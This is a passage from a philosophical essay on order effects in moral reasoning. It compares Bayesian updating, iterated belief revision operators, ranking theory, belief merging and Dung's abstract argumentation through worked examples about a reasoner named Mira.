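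In this model, the intuition by itself raises Mira's credence that the source is unreliable from 0.2 to 0.31, which may look odd. It does so because an unreliable source would produce this intuition more often than a reliable one. Gallow objects that an experience shouldn't cast doubt on its source when an unreliable source was no more likely to produce that experience than its opposite. The model is consistent with this. If an unreliable source would give Mira the intuition half the time, her credence in unreliability stays at 0.2. Her credence in the principle then rises to 0.82, and still returns to 0.5 if she learns that the source is unreliable.

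Several intuitions may come from the same source. Suppose Mira considers ten pairs of children and has the same intuition each time, with the chances in the first version of the model applying separately to each pair. If each intuition multiplied the odds of the principle by 3.5, she would become practically certain of it. In the model, her credence never rises above 5/6, or about 0.83, because more intuitions don't help rule out an unreliable source that would have produced all of them anyway. A single argument debunking their source could therefore cancel the support from all ten.

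### What the starting credences must contain

Gallow objects to this kind of model because a person can also be wrong about appearances. Suppose Sabeen may have taken a drug that makes her misjudge how the cube looks to her. If she treats "the cube appears red" as certain, or applies Jeffrey's rule to it alone, learning about the drug can't undermine it. She could retreat to "the cube appears to appear red", but a holist would look for something to undermine that as well. Similarly, Mira might discover that what she took for a moral intuition was only reluctance to part with her money.

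A Bayesian can always add rows to the table for any particular underminer, and the argument for order-independence will still hold. But the table grows quickly. Ten possible faults in Mira's sources, each present or absent, would give 2,048 rows for a single principle.

People also may not have anything they could use as the input. Konek describes a pathologist who looks at cells under a microscope and becomes 80% confident that they show a certain kind of cancer. She may be a good judge without knowing which features of the cells convinced her, so there may be no proposition about those features for her to condition on. Moral intuitions are often like this. In the model, though, Mira only has to notice that she has the intuition, not know what produced it.

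The larger drawback is that, before Mira has the intuition, she must already have some credence that its source is unreliable and an estimate of how often an unreliable source would give her this intuition. If she had been certain that the source was reliable, the intuition would have raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.9, and updating on the discovery that the source was unreliable would have required dividing by zero. The model therefore does not directly help with debunking arguments nobody had thought of.

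She could add the missing rows later and work out what her credences would have been if they had been there from the start. But by then she has had the intuition and may have grown attached to the principle. If the attachment makes her choose a lower figure for unreliability than she would have chosen earlier, her credences will again depend on the order in which she considered the evidence.

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, raises a related doubt about rescuing strict conditioning in this way. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one coin landed heads. If you read this on a sign, the probability that both did is 1/3. If you see one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, the probability is 1/2. A defender of strict conditioning can get both answers right by including how you learned this in the evidence. Yablo doesn't reject this outright, but points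 out that almost any change of mind can be made to fit the rule afterwards if one adds enough detail. A rule that people can only fit to their conclusions afterwards doesn't help them decide what to conclude.

Mira's model can give guidance if she chooses the numbers in advance, but for a moral principle these numbers are as hard to justify as a Bayes factor for Singer's argument. On an idealizing view, whether the principle is true for Mira may depend on how she reacts to the debunking argument itself. Evolution presumably also explains why she cares more about her own child than about a stranger's. If she would still care this way after fully understanding that explanation, then on an idealizing view it doesn't debunk anything. She can learn from biology where both attitudes came from, but not which of them to put in the "unreliable" rows.

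## Why rules for revising beliefs favour the latest input

Credences let Mira become less confident in a principle without dropping it. Belief revision theory, the second formal language, deals instead with what a person accepts or rejects. Its standard version is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. When a new sentence conflicts with a person's old beliefs, as in Mira's oyster case, logic doesn't determine which belief to give up.

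The AGM theory doesn't determine it either. It sets conditions, called postulates, on any reasonable way of choosing. After revising by a new sentence, a person should:

- believe the new sentence (the success postulate)
- have consistent beliefs, unless the new sentence contradicts itself
- believe everything that follows from their beliefs
- reach the same result if the sentence had come in different but equivalent words
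- just add the sentence and draw the consequences, if it is consistent with their old beliefs.

Two more postulates cover conjunctions. If *b* is consistent with what the person believes after revising by *a*, then revising by "*a* and *b*" gives the same result as revising by *a* and then adding *b*.

Belief revision can be modelled with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A person ranks the worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed, and believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones. When they receive a new sentence, they believe whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds where that sentence is true. Later work showed that the operators that satisfy the AGM postulates are exactly the ones that fit this model.

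### From one revision to several

The picture determines which worlds are at the top after a revision, but not how to rank the rest. The person therefore has new beliefs but no ranking to guide the next revision. *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) illustrates the gap with an example from the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. You meet a woman who seems smart and rich, and you consider the two traits unrelated. You then get evidence that she isn't smart, which turns out to be false. This shouldn't affect your belief that she is rich, but the AGM postulates allow you to lose it.

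In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl proposed four more postulates. Suppose a person receives *a* and then *b*.

1. If *b* implies *a*, they should end up with the same beliefs as if they had received only *b*.
2. If *b* contradicts *a*, they should also end up with the same beliefs as if they had received only *b*.
3. If they would have believed *a* after receiving only *b*, they should believe it after receiving both.
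4. If they would not have rejected *a* after receiving only *b*, they should not reject it after receiving both.

In terms of worlds, revising by *a* must not change the order among worlds where *a* is true, or among worlds where it is false. A world where *a* is true may rise relative to one where it is false, but never fall. The second postulate solves the problem of the rich woman. Under this postulate, learning that she isn't smart and then that she is must have the same result as learning only that she is smart, which you already believed.

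### The conflict with order-independence

If neither *a* nor not-*a* contradicts itself, no operator that satisfies the success postulate and keeps beliefs consistent can be order-independent.

- By success, (*K* ∗ *a*) ∗ not-*a* includes not-*a*.
- By success, (*K* ∗ not-*a*) ∗ *a* includes *a*.
- If the two results were the same, the person would believe both *a* and not-*a*, which consistency forbids.

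The second Darwiche-Pearl postulate goes further by requiring that someone who receives *a* and then not-*a* must have exactly the beliefs they would have had after receiving only not-*a*.

At the other extreme, the AGM postulates guarantee that order makes no difference to a person's beliefs if neither input would lead them to reject the other. Both orders then give the same result as revising by "*a* and *b*". The outcome depends on the operator in cases between these extremes, where both sentences could be true but the person finds them hard to combine, as Mira does with the two views about strangers.

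Let *S* be "people in rich countries must give up luxuries to help strangers" and *T* be "close ties are reasons in their own right". Suppose Mira begins by thinking that exactly one of these is right, but has no opinion about which. In her ranking, "only *S*" and "only *T*" are tied at the top, and "both" and "neither" are tied below them. She could revise this ranking with any of three well-known operators.

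- **Natural revision**, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible worlds in which the new sentence is true to the top, and changes nothing else.
- **Restrained revision** does the same, but also breaks any remaining tie between a world in which the sentence is true and one in which it is false, in favour of the first. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, introduced it as a replacement for natural revision.
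- **Lexicographic revision**, which Abhaya Nayak developed, puts every world in which the sentence is true above every world in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

The table shows Mira's ranking after both inputs, with the most plausible world first.

| Operator | *S*, then *T* | *T*, then *S* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | only *T*; only *S*; both and neither tied | only *S*; only *T*; both and neither tied |
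| Restrained | only *T*; only *S*; both; neither | only *S*; only *T*; both; neither |
| Lexicographic | both; only *T*; only *S*; neither | both; only *S*; only *T*; neither |

With natural or restrained revision, Mira accepts whichever sentence came last and rejects the other. The operators differ in how her inputs affect the ranking of the possibilities she currently rejects. Suppose she next concludes that *S* and *T* are either both true or both false. With restrained revision she then accepts both, but with natural revision she has no opinion about either, as if she had never received an argument for them.

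With lexicographic revision, she accepts both sentences whichever comes first, but the order still affects the rest of her ranking. If she later decides that *S* and *T* can't both be right, she will keep whichever she received last.

Darwiche and Pearl discussed a case with the same structure. We believe that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. We then get persuasive evidence against John, and later against Mary. They thought we should conclude that both were involved, as lexicographic revision does. Booth and Meyer reply that this assumes recent information takes precedence over older information, which it shouldn't always do. In their counterexample, we see a red creature from far away. A local says that since it is red, it must be a bird. The creature then comes closer and clearly isn't a bird. Lexicographic revision requires us to keep the local's claim, because it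 is more recent than our first sighting, and so to conclude that the creature wasn't red. Restrained revision lets us continue to believe that it is red.

Jin and Thielscher (2006) give a moral example in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*. Throughout her childhood, Alice's parents taught her that a person who has told a lie is not good. After a first date she believes that Bob is good, and then a reliable friend tells her that he is a liar. Under lexicographic revision, Alice must keep believing that Bob is good and give up what her parents taught her, however firmly she believed it. Jin and Thielscher think it at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob, and I agree, because one good date seems a poor reason to give up a principle.

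### Losing beliefs that nothing has challenged

Natural revision has a worse problem. Suppose Mira believes that fish feel pain and has no opinion about whether promises to the dead are binding. She then hears an argument that convinces her they are binding. Later, she learns that fish don't feel pain. Under natural revision, she loses her new belief about promises, although the news about fish had nothing to do with it. If she had learned about fish before hearing the argument, she would have kept both new beliefs.

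This happens because the argument about promises moved up only the most plausible world in which such promises are binding, and fish feel pain in that world. The argument didn't change the ranking among worlds in which fish don't feel pain. When she learns that fish don't feel pain and considers only those worlds, the ones where such promises are binding are still tied with the ones where they aren't.

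Natural revision satisfies all the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates. Jin and Thielscher conclude that the postulates are too permissive, because they let a person cancel everything they have recently learned as soon as they meet a contradiction. They propose adding a postulate, Independence, which says that if receiving *b* alone would not lead a person to reject *a*, then someone who receives *a* and then *b* should still believe *a*. In terms of worlds, if a world where *a* is true was at least as plausible as one where *a* is false, then revising by *a* must make the first strictly more plausible than the second. Booth and Meyer proposed the same condition independently. Restrained and lexicographic revision satisfy it, so under either one Mira keeps her belief about promises.

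Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, agrees with the idea behind the remedy but objects to the notion of independence that Jin and Thielscher use to explain it. They count one belief as independent of another if someone would still hold the first after learning that the second is false. But someone can still hold a belief after learning something that is some evidence against it, in which case the two beliefs aren't independent.

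### One input or two

The second Darwiche-Pearl postulate is the most disputed of the four. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez object to it with an example about an electric circuit. You know nothing about the circuit until someone tells you that its adder and multiplier are both working. Someone else then tells you that the adder is broken. You have no reason to stop believing that the multiplier works. But "the adder is broken" contradicts "the adder and the multiplier are both working", so the postulate requires you to believe what you would have believed without the first message, which means having no opinion about the multiplier.

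Jin and Thielscher reply that the postulate treats each input as indivisible. If you had learned that the adder works and then, separately, that the multiplier works, Independence would let you keep the second belief. They also point out that the second postulate closely resembles the first, which almost everyone accepts. If learning *a* gives you no reason to reorder the worlds in which *a* is true, why should it give you a reason to reorder the others?

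This reply answers the example, but it makes the result depend on how someone divides information into inputs, so the rule isn't divisible in Cripps's sense. That matters a good deal for moral arguments such as Singer's, which contains a judgment about the pond, a general principle about preventing harm, and a claim that distance is irrelevant. If Mira takes in all three as one sentence and later rejects the claim about distance, the second postulate requires her to go back to whatever she would have thought about the pond without the argument. If she takes them in one at a time, she can keep the other two. It seems implausible that her view of a drowning child should depend on how the argument is divided into sentences.

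There are published counterexamples to all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates. Aravanis and colleagues identify a more general problem, which concerns the seemingly reasonable requirement that new information about one subject should leave beliefs about unrelated subjects unchanged. They prove that no operator satisfying the AGM postulates can meet a standard version of this requirement together with even one of the four. They still describe the Darwiche-Pearl approach as the dominant one.

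### Which rankings a person can reach

*Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore 2025) studies which rankings each revision rule can produce through some series of inputs. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision can all take a person from complete ignorance, where every world is tied, to any ranking. They can also reverse any ranking, so none of them leaves a person permanently stuck with their starting ranking.

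The same flexibility gives a lot of power to whoever arranges the inputs. Suppose a series of speakers convinces Mira first that only *S* is right, then that only *T* is, then that both are, and finally that neither is. With any of the three operators, each speech moves one world to the top, so she ends up with the ranking "neither, both, only *T*, only *S*". If the speakers appear in the opposite order, her final ranking is reversed. Liberatore's proof uses the same method to produce a given ranking, presenting its least plausible worlds first and its most plausible worlds last.

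However, none of the three operators can make two worlds equally plausible once the person has ranked one above the other. If Mira comes to think "only *S*" more plausible than "only *T*", later inputs can reverse her preference but can't restore the tie she started with. Some other operators can create ties by erasing distinctions, but no operator can return a person to complete ignorance if it satisfies the success postulate and leaves beliefs unchanged when the input is a truism. In complete ignorance every world is among the most plausible. By success, the last input must be true in all of them, so it must be a truism. Since a truism leaves beliefs unchanged, the person must already have been completely ignorant before receiving it. Sobel's imagined judge, who forgets each life before living the next, would therefore need an operation other than revision.

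### Giving plausibility a number

Ranking theory, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988, assigns numbers to worlds instead of only ordering them. Each world has a rank, usually a whole number, that measures how strongly the person disbelieves it, and at least one world has rank 0. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. A person believes a sentence if its negation has a rank above 0, and the belief is firmer when the negation's rank is higher.

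Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision II*, describes two ways to update on a sentence *a* with a number *n*. Spohn's own rule sets the final firmness of the belief in *a* to *n*:

new rank of *w* = old rank of *w* − old rank of *a*, if *a* is true in *w*

new rank of *w* = old rank of *w* − old rank of not-*a* + *n*, if *a* is false in *w*

The other rule, from Prakash Shenoy, adds *n* to the rank of every world in which *a* is false, then lowers all the ranks equally so that the lowest is 0 again.

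Suppose Mira's two tied favourites have rank 0 and the other two worlds have rank 1, and each argument comes with the number 2.

| | Only *S* | Only *T* | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set *S* to 2, then *T* to 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Set *T* to 2, then *S* to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Shift by 2 for *S* and for *T*, in either order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

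With Spohn's rule, Mira believes both sentences whichever comes first, but she holds the later one with firmness 2 and the earlier one with firmness 1. With Shenoy's rule, she holds both with firmness 1 in either order, because the rule adds up the shifts that apply to each world, and the total is the same in any order.

This contrast parallels the one between Jeffrey's rule and Field's repair, as Huber also notes. Ranking theory has some of the same difficulties. Someone has to decide how large a shift each argument deserves and whether a similar argument should count again. Weisberg's objection about undermining evidence also applies, since two independent sentences remain independent after an update on one of them.

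Shenoy's rule avoids the conflict between success and order-independence by giving up success. If Mira starts with no opinion about *S* and hears an argument for it with a shift of 3 and one against it with a shift of 2, she believes *S* with firmness 1, even if the argument against came last. Jin and Thielscher's own operator keeps success. It lowers the ranks of the worlds in which the new sentence is true until one of them reaches 0, then adds a fixed number to the ranks of the worlds in which it is false. Repeated support for a sentence builds up, as with Shenoy's rule, but the person always believes the latest sentence, so by the proof above, order must matter.

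Huber measures how strongly someone disbelieves a sentence by the number of independent, barely reliable sources it would take to make them give up that disbelief. A more reliable source should get a larger number, so seeing the rain counts for more than hearing a forecast. For moral claims, one might instead count independent arguments of some minimal strength, but it is less clear what would make two arguments independent.

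### When later inputs deserve priority

The case for recency priority, the tendency to let later inputs override earlier ones, assumes that new evidence describes an unchanging world and is more reliable than the person's existing beliefs. Jin and Thielscher explain that the AGM theory is for situations of this kind. The assumption often holds in factual inquiry, for example when people get a closer look, call in an expert, or see for themselves that it is sunny after a forecast of rain.

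Some moral arguments also improve with time. A philosopher who replies to Singer has read Singer and may have found a mistake. Someone who has cared for a dying parent may understand family obligations better than they did at twenty. These later inputs deserve more weight because they are better informed, but the order in which Mira meets them is only a rough guide to how well informed they are. If she reads a newspaper's correction before the original story, she should still believe the correction, and the same goes for a reply to Singer that she reads before Singer. In an idealization procedure, where someone works through a fixed list of arguments, coming last on the list is no sign of quality.

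A better defence of recency is that Mira knows all the other arguments by the time she hears the last one, so she judges it with more information than she had when she judged the first. I think this is right, but it means she should reassess the first argument using everything she now knows. It gives her no reason to let the last argument override the first.

Defenders of the success postulate can also reply that by "input" they mean a sentence the person has already decided to accept. Alice, for example, chooses to believe her friend before she revises anything. The theory then requires Mira only to revise consistently once she has accepted a conclusion, not to accept every argument she hears. But in that case, much of the effect of order may occur before the theory applies. In the opening example, when Mira has already accepted Singer's conclusion, she hears the argument from close ties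 as a clever defence of favouritism. She never accepts its conclusion, so there is no input for a revision operator to apply to.

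## Merging and simultaneous revision

A revision operator handles inputs one at a time, so it applies each new input to a state that earlier inputs have already shaped. A merging operator instead combines a collection of possibly conflicting inputs into one consistent view all at once. The collection is a multiset, which does not record the order in which the inputs arrived, so *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) calls merging operators "trivially commutative".

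Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, set out nine postulates for merging. In words, they require that:

- the result respects any constraint the person treats as fixed, and is consistent if the constraint is
- if the inputs are compatible with each other and with the constraint, the person accepts them all
- logically equivalent inputs have the same effect
- a merger of two inputs favours neither of them
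- if two collections, merged separately, leave some possibilities in common, merging them together selects exactly those
- if the person narrows the options and some of the best ones remain, those are still the best.

Merging replaces the success postulate with a ban on favouring either of two inputs. If Mira merges "killing oysters for food is wrong" with "killing oysters for food is not wrong", she ends up with no opinion, whereas a revision operator would leave her believing whichever came last.

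Konieczny and Pino Pérez also point out that revision is a special case of merging, in which the person merges a single item, their old beliefs, and treats the new sentence as the fixed constraint. So someone who follows the success postulate accepts each input without question when it arrives, but can reconsider it once the next one arrives.

### Scoring possibilities by distance

The most common way to merge inputs is to measure how far each possible world is from each input, add up each world's distances, and keep the worlds with the lowest total. Under the Hamming distance, a world's distance from an input is the smallest number of basic sentences whose truth values would have to change to make the input true.

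Let *p* be "distance makes no moral difference" and *q* be "letting someone die can be as bad as killing them". Mira reads an essay that argues for "*p* and *q*", hears a friend argue for "not *p*", and reads a book that argues for "*p*".

| Which claims are true | Distance from "*p* and *q*" | Distance from "not *p*" | Distance from "*p*" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
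| Only *p* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only *q* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Mira accepts both claims in all six orders, because the totals are sums. Under the success postulate, she would reject *p* whenever her friend spoke last. If she had started with no opinions and followed the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, in those cases she would also have no opinion about *q*, although nobody had argued against it.

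Adding up the distances is only one way to combine them. In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, four co-owners of a block of flats are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building any two will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind paying. The third wants nothing built and no increase, and the fourth wants the tennis court and the car park but no increase. Adding the distances favours building everything, which puts the third owner at the maximum distance of 4. A different rule makes the largest distance as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It favours building only the tennis court or only the car park, either of which keeps every owner within a distance of 2.

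Neither rule depends on order, so order-independence can't settle which one Mira should use. The second rule also produces an outcome that none of the owners proposed. That may be a sensible compromise about a building, but when doctors recommend different treatments, choosing one is better than mixing them. Moral views could be like either case.

The result also depends on which sentences count as basic. Suppose Mira hears a second argument against *p* instead of reading the book. The totals, from top to bottom, become 2, 3, 1 and 2, so she rejects *p* but keeps *q*. Now suppose the basic sentences are instead *p* and "*p* and *q* are either both true or both false". "Neither" then differs from "both" in one basic sentence, while "only *q*" differs from it in two. The totals become 2, 3, 2 and 1, so she rejects *q* as well. Changing the basic sentences has reversed her view about letting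 people die, even though she has heard the same arguments.

### Merging inputs as they arrive

Schwind and Konieczny (2020), in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, use merging to define a rule for revising beliefs one input at a time. Their order-independence postulate requires that, from any starting state, a list of inputs lead to the same beliefs in every order. The postulate mentions only beliefs, but it also constrains how someone would respond to later inputs, because it applies to lists of any length. Suppose two orders gave Mira the same beliefs but left her disposed to react differently to some further input. Adding that input to the end of both lists would then give her different beliefs, which would violate the postulate.

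Their rule keeps a list of inputs and merges the whole list again whenever a new input arrives. The merging operator must be a *majority* operator, such as one based on summed distances, so that any input prevails if it is repeated often enough. This gives a weaker version of success, because a new input need not prevail immediately. The rule satisfies the order-independence postulate because merging ignores the order of the list.

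Giving up immediate success doesn't by itself guarantee order-independence. Schwind and Konieczny discuss earlier rules, called improvement operators, under which each input makes a sentence only slightly more plausible. With three standard improvement operators, someone who starts with no opinion and receives *p*, *p* and "not *p*", in that order, ends with no opinion, but they end up accepting *p* if "not *p*" comes first.

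In a longer example, Yuko asks her friends about two products. One friend recommends the first product and another the second. Six friends then advise against both, and two more recommend both. With any of the three improvement operators, Yuko decides to buy both products after the last two replies, and she would do so no matter how many more warnings had come before them. This gives the last two friends too much influence, because their replies are no more reliable than the earlier ones.

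All but one of Schwind and Konieczny's majority merging operators violate the second Darwiche-Pearl postulate, which requires a person to forget an input entirely once a later one contradicts it. Mira violated it when she heard one argument for "*p* and *q*" and two against *p* but kept *q*. The exception is "drastic" merging, which scores a world 0 for each input that is true in it and 1 for each input that is false. "Only *q*" and "neither" then tie with a total of 1, so Mira has no opinion about *q*. Schwind and Konieczny are happy to accept the violations and cite Daniel Lehmann's reason for keeping *q*, which is that a long conjunction found to be false may still be almost correct, with only one or two parts wrong.

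They also prove that a plausibility ranking doesn't contain enough information to continue merging. Suppose Mira considers only *p*, and has heard either one argument for it or five. In both cases, her ranking puts the world where *p* is true above the world where it is false. She then hears one argument against *p*. If she had heard one argument for it, she should have no opinion, but if she had heard five, she should still accept *p*. No rule that uses only her ranking and the new input can give both answers.

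Mira can solve this problem by adding up distances, because she can then keep a running total for each possible world and discard the inputs. With drastic merging, each input adds 1 to the total of every world in which it is false. This is Shenoy's rule from ranking theory with a shift of 1.

### Reliability instead of recency

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, treat ordinary iterated revision as merging with arbitrarily chosen priorities. They argue that if the world isn't changing, there is no reason to trust a report more because it came later. Someone who comes home to three phone messages from friends independently describing a party shouldn't care which was recorded first. Historians may even trust older reports more, because the writers were closer to the events.

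In *prioritized merging*, each input has a level of reliability. One method is to merge the inputs on the highest level first, then merge those on the next level with the first result as a fixed constraint, and continue downward. This is ordinary merging if all the inputs are on one level, and iterated revision if each input has its own level and later inputs always have higher levels.

Once reliability sets the levels, the order of arrival drops out. A newspaper's correction outranks the original story whichever Mira reads first.

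In this framework, a person's prior beliefs are inputs like any others, so they also need a level. Mira would therefore have to decide how reliable the values she grew up with are. No argument can dislodge them if she puts them alone on the highest level, and any conflicting argument will override them if she puts them on the lowest.

The levels are also strict, so a hundred inputs on one level can't outweigh a single conflicting input on the level above. Delgrande and colleagues suggest studying softer priorities, under which enough weaker inputs could outweigh a stronger one. These seem better suited to moral reflection, since many independent cases, each slightly doubtful, might together give someone good reason to abandon a principle they were fairly sure of.

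### Accepting several sentences at once

A person may also accept several new sentences together. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, give an example in which a reliable source tells you that Alice and Bob both went to a party, and you later learn that Alice didn't go. If you treated the report as the single sentence "Alice and Bob went", you would also give up your belief about Bob under the leading revision operators. Delgrande and Jin propose revising by a set of sentences instead, here "Alice went" and "Bob went". You then keep your belief about Bob, unless you have a reason to connect the two, such as knowing that they are a couple.

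Revising by a set at first produces the same beliefs as revising by the conjunction of its members. But the two methods rank possibilities differently, which affects the resulting beliefs when a later input contradicts one member. Suppose Mira has no opinion about *a* or *b* and treats them as unrelated.

| Input | Ranking afterwards, most plausible first | Beliefs if she then learns "not *b*" |
| --- | --- | --- |
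| The sentence "*a* and *b*" | both; only *a*, only *b* and neither tied | not *b*, no opinion about *a* |
| The set containing *a* and *b* | both; only *a* and only *b* tied; neither | not *b*, but still *a* |

This helps with Singer's argument. If Mira accepts its parts as a set and later rejects the claim about distance, she can keep the rest.

Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, show how to construct such a ranking from any standard revision operator that works on rankings. Mira first revises her original ranking by each sentence separately. Revising by *a* puts "both" and "only *a*" at the top, and revising by *b* puts "both" and "only *b*" at the top. She then combines the two rankings as if they were queues. At each stage she takes the worlds at the front of either queue, gives them the next place in the combined ranking, and removes them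 from both queues. In the first stage she takes "both", "only *a*" and "only *b*", which leaves "neither" for the second.

At this point Mira would believe only that at least one of *a* and *b* is true. So she finally revises by "*a* and *b*", which moves "both" to the top and gives the ranking in the lower row of the table. This version of the method treats all the queues alike, so it doesn't matter which sentence she lists first.

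Delgrande and Jin disagree with Chandler and Booth about how much a person should keep believing. One of Delgrande and Jin's postulates requires that someone who accepts a set of sentences and then learns that some are false continue to believe the rest whenever this is logically consistent. Chandler and Booth object with a variation on the example of the adder and the multiplier. Suppose you were convinced from the start that a friend had set up the circuit so that either both parts work or neither does. You then come to believe that both work, and later that the multiplier doesn't. You could consistently go on believing that the adder works, but your earlier belief about the circuit gives you a reason to doubt it. Chandler and Booth conclude that a person should keep the remaining sentences as far as their prior beliefs allow, even if it would be consistent to keep more. This seems right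 for moral arguments too, since someone may accept a principle only because of a judgment that they later give up.

Parallel revision is order-independent only within a set. It keeps the success postulate for the set as a whole, so a later set still overrides an earlier one. It also cannot resolve a conflict inside a set. If the set contains both *p* and "not *p*", the person ends up with inconsistent beliefs under Delgrande and Jin's approach, although a later revision can restore consistency and keep the set's other members. Mira could not have used it to combine the essay, her friend's argument and the book.

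### Weights, memory and repeated arguments

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes merging as combining "independent and equally reliable" sources. Moral inputs may be neither independent nor equally reliable. Giving equal weight to a vivid story, a careful argument and a friend's passing remark is as much a choice on Mira's part as any other weighting, and as hard to justify as a Bayes factor for Singer's argument.

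The independence of sources matters because majority merging counts repeated reports separately. In Yuko's example, summed Hamming distances give "neither product is good" a total of 6 and "both are good" a total of 12, so she buys nothing. Suppose five of the six friends who warned her had never tried the products and were repeating what the sixth had said. If she counts those six warnings as one, the total for "neither" stays at 6 but the total for "both" falls to 2, so she buys both products.

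*A Forgetting-based Approach to Merging Knowledge Bases* (2013) describes a property called *majority independence*, under which an operator ignores repeated inputs. No merging operator can have both this property and the majority property, under which enough copies of an input guarantee its acceptance. Suppose Mira merges one copy of *p* with one copy of "not *p*" using an operator that has both. Enough extra copies of *p* would make her accept *p*, but extra copies can't change the result, so she must accept *p* already. By the same reasoning she must accept "not *p*", which makes her view inconsistent.

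Neither property is quite right for moral arguments. The stories about the pond, the burning house and the railway line are different inputs, so an operator that ignores exact copies would still count all three, even if they rely on a single intuition about rescue. Two people may also reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons, and those reasons together should count for more than either one alone. Mira can count correctly only if she knows where the inputs came from as well as what they conclude. Otherwise, whoever decides how many versions of an argument she reads can influence the result, even though the order has no effect.

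This also limits how much Mira can safely forget. Running totals are enough for adding up distances, but if she later discovers that two inputs had the same source, she can correct the totals only if she remembers what those inputs were. Under the rule that reduces the largest distance first, she must remember more from the start, because the rule compares complete lists of distances.

Even with merging, new inputs arrive in sequence. Mira has to decide how much to give this year before she has heard next year's arguments, and what she believes now may affect what she reads next. Schwind and Konieczny also assume that a separate process has already selected the inputs credible enough to include. If the Mira who heard Singer first leaves out the argument from close ties because she found it unconvincing, the two Miras will merge different collections. To prevent this, she would have to record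 the arguments themselves and reconsider which to include as her views change.

She also can't just list the conclusions of her arguments. Suppose one input is "distance matters", based on her intuition about the two children, and another is "my intuitions about distance come from an unreliable source". These sentences are logically consistent, so the merging postulates require her to accept both. The second input should remove her reason for accepting the first, but a list of conclusions doesn't show which arguments undermine which others.

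## Judging a whole set of arguments at once

Abstract argumentation, a theory from artificial intelligence research, records little more than which arguments attack which. The computer scientist Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, treats each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow from one point to another. Rules then determine which sets of arguments, called extensions, a person can accept together.

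Suppose Mira considers three arguments:

- **A:** Killing one person to save five is permissible, because five deaths are worse than one.
- **B:** It is not permissible if it uses the one person as a means, which nobody may do.
- **C:** The intuition behind B is unreliable, because people's judgments about such cases depend on the order in which they read them.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Like the debunking arguments discussed earlier, C only removes a reason for rejecting A.

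### Rules for accepting arguments together

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks any argument in it. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. In Mira's example, the set containing only A is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks B. The set containing A and C is admissible, since C attacks B and nothing attacks C.

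Dung defines several kinds of extension, including these:

- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The **grounded extension** is the most cautious of the three. It contains only what Mira reaches by the following steps.

1. Accept every argument that no remaining argument attacks.
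2. Remove every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to accept.

Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. Mira starts with the empty set and applies *F* until the result stops changing. Nothing attacks C, so *F*(∅) = {C}. C defends A against B, so *F*({C}) = {A, C}. Applying *F* again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. Mira therefore accepts that the killing is permissible.

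A fourth argument, **D**, attacks C on the grounds that order has little effect on the judgments that support B, which are about pushing a man in front of a trolley. With D added, the arrows run D → C → B → A. Mira accepts D, removes C, accepts B and removes A. The grounded extension is {B, D}, so she no longer accepts that the killing is permissible.

Dung proved that if there is no endless chain of arguments in which each attacks the one before, there is exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded extension and the only stable one. For a finite set of arguments, the condition is that the attacks never form a loop. Neither version of Mira's example has a loop, so all three definitions give the same answer in each.

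### Adding arguments in different orders

The table shows which arguments Mira accepts as she hears A, B, C and D in three different orders.

| Order | After one argument | After two | After three | After four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | A | B | A and C | B and D |
| D, C, B, A | D | D | B and D | B and D |
| C, A, D, B | C | A and C | A and D | B and D |

She may change her mind about A several times or never accept it, but she ends up accepting B and D in all 24 orders. The extension depends only on the arguments and the arrows between them, not on when she heard each argument.

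Dung's paper begins with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". D has the last word in the sense that nothing attacks it, even when Mira hears it first.

Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014), in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, study what happens when someone adds a single argument. Their Priority to Recency property, inspired by the success postulate, requires the new argument to belong to every extension. The property holds whenever nothing attacks the new argument, but it can fail otherwise, as in the second row of the table, where Mira rejects C as soon as she hears it. Cayrol and colleagues also prove that a new argument can remove an accepted one from the grounded extension only if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the new argument to the old one. A path of three arrows leads from D to A, so D can overturn A without attacking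 it directly.

Mira has to remember the arguments she has rejected. Suppose she later hears an argument E, which attacks D on the grounds that the experiments tested too few people. She should then accept E, C and A. If she had forgotten A and C after rejecting them, she would accept E and B, because she would no longer remember the best objection to B.

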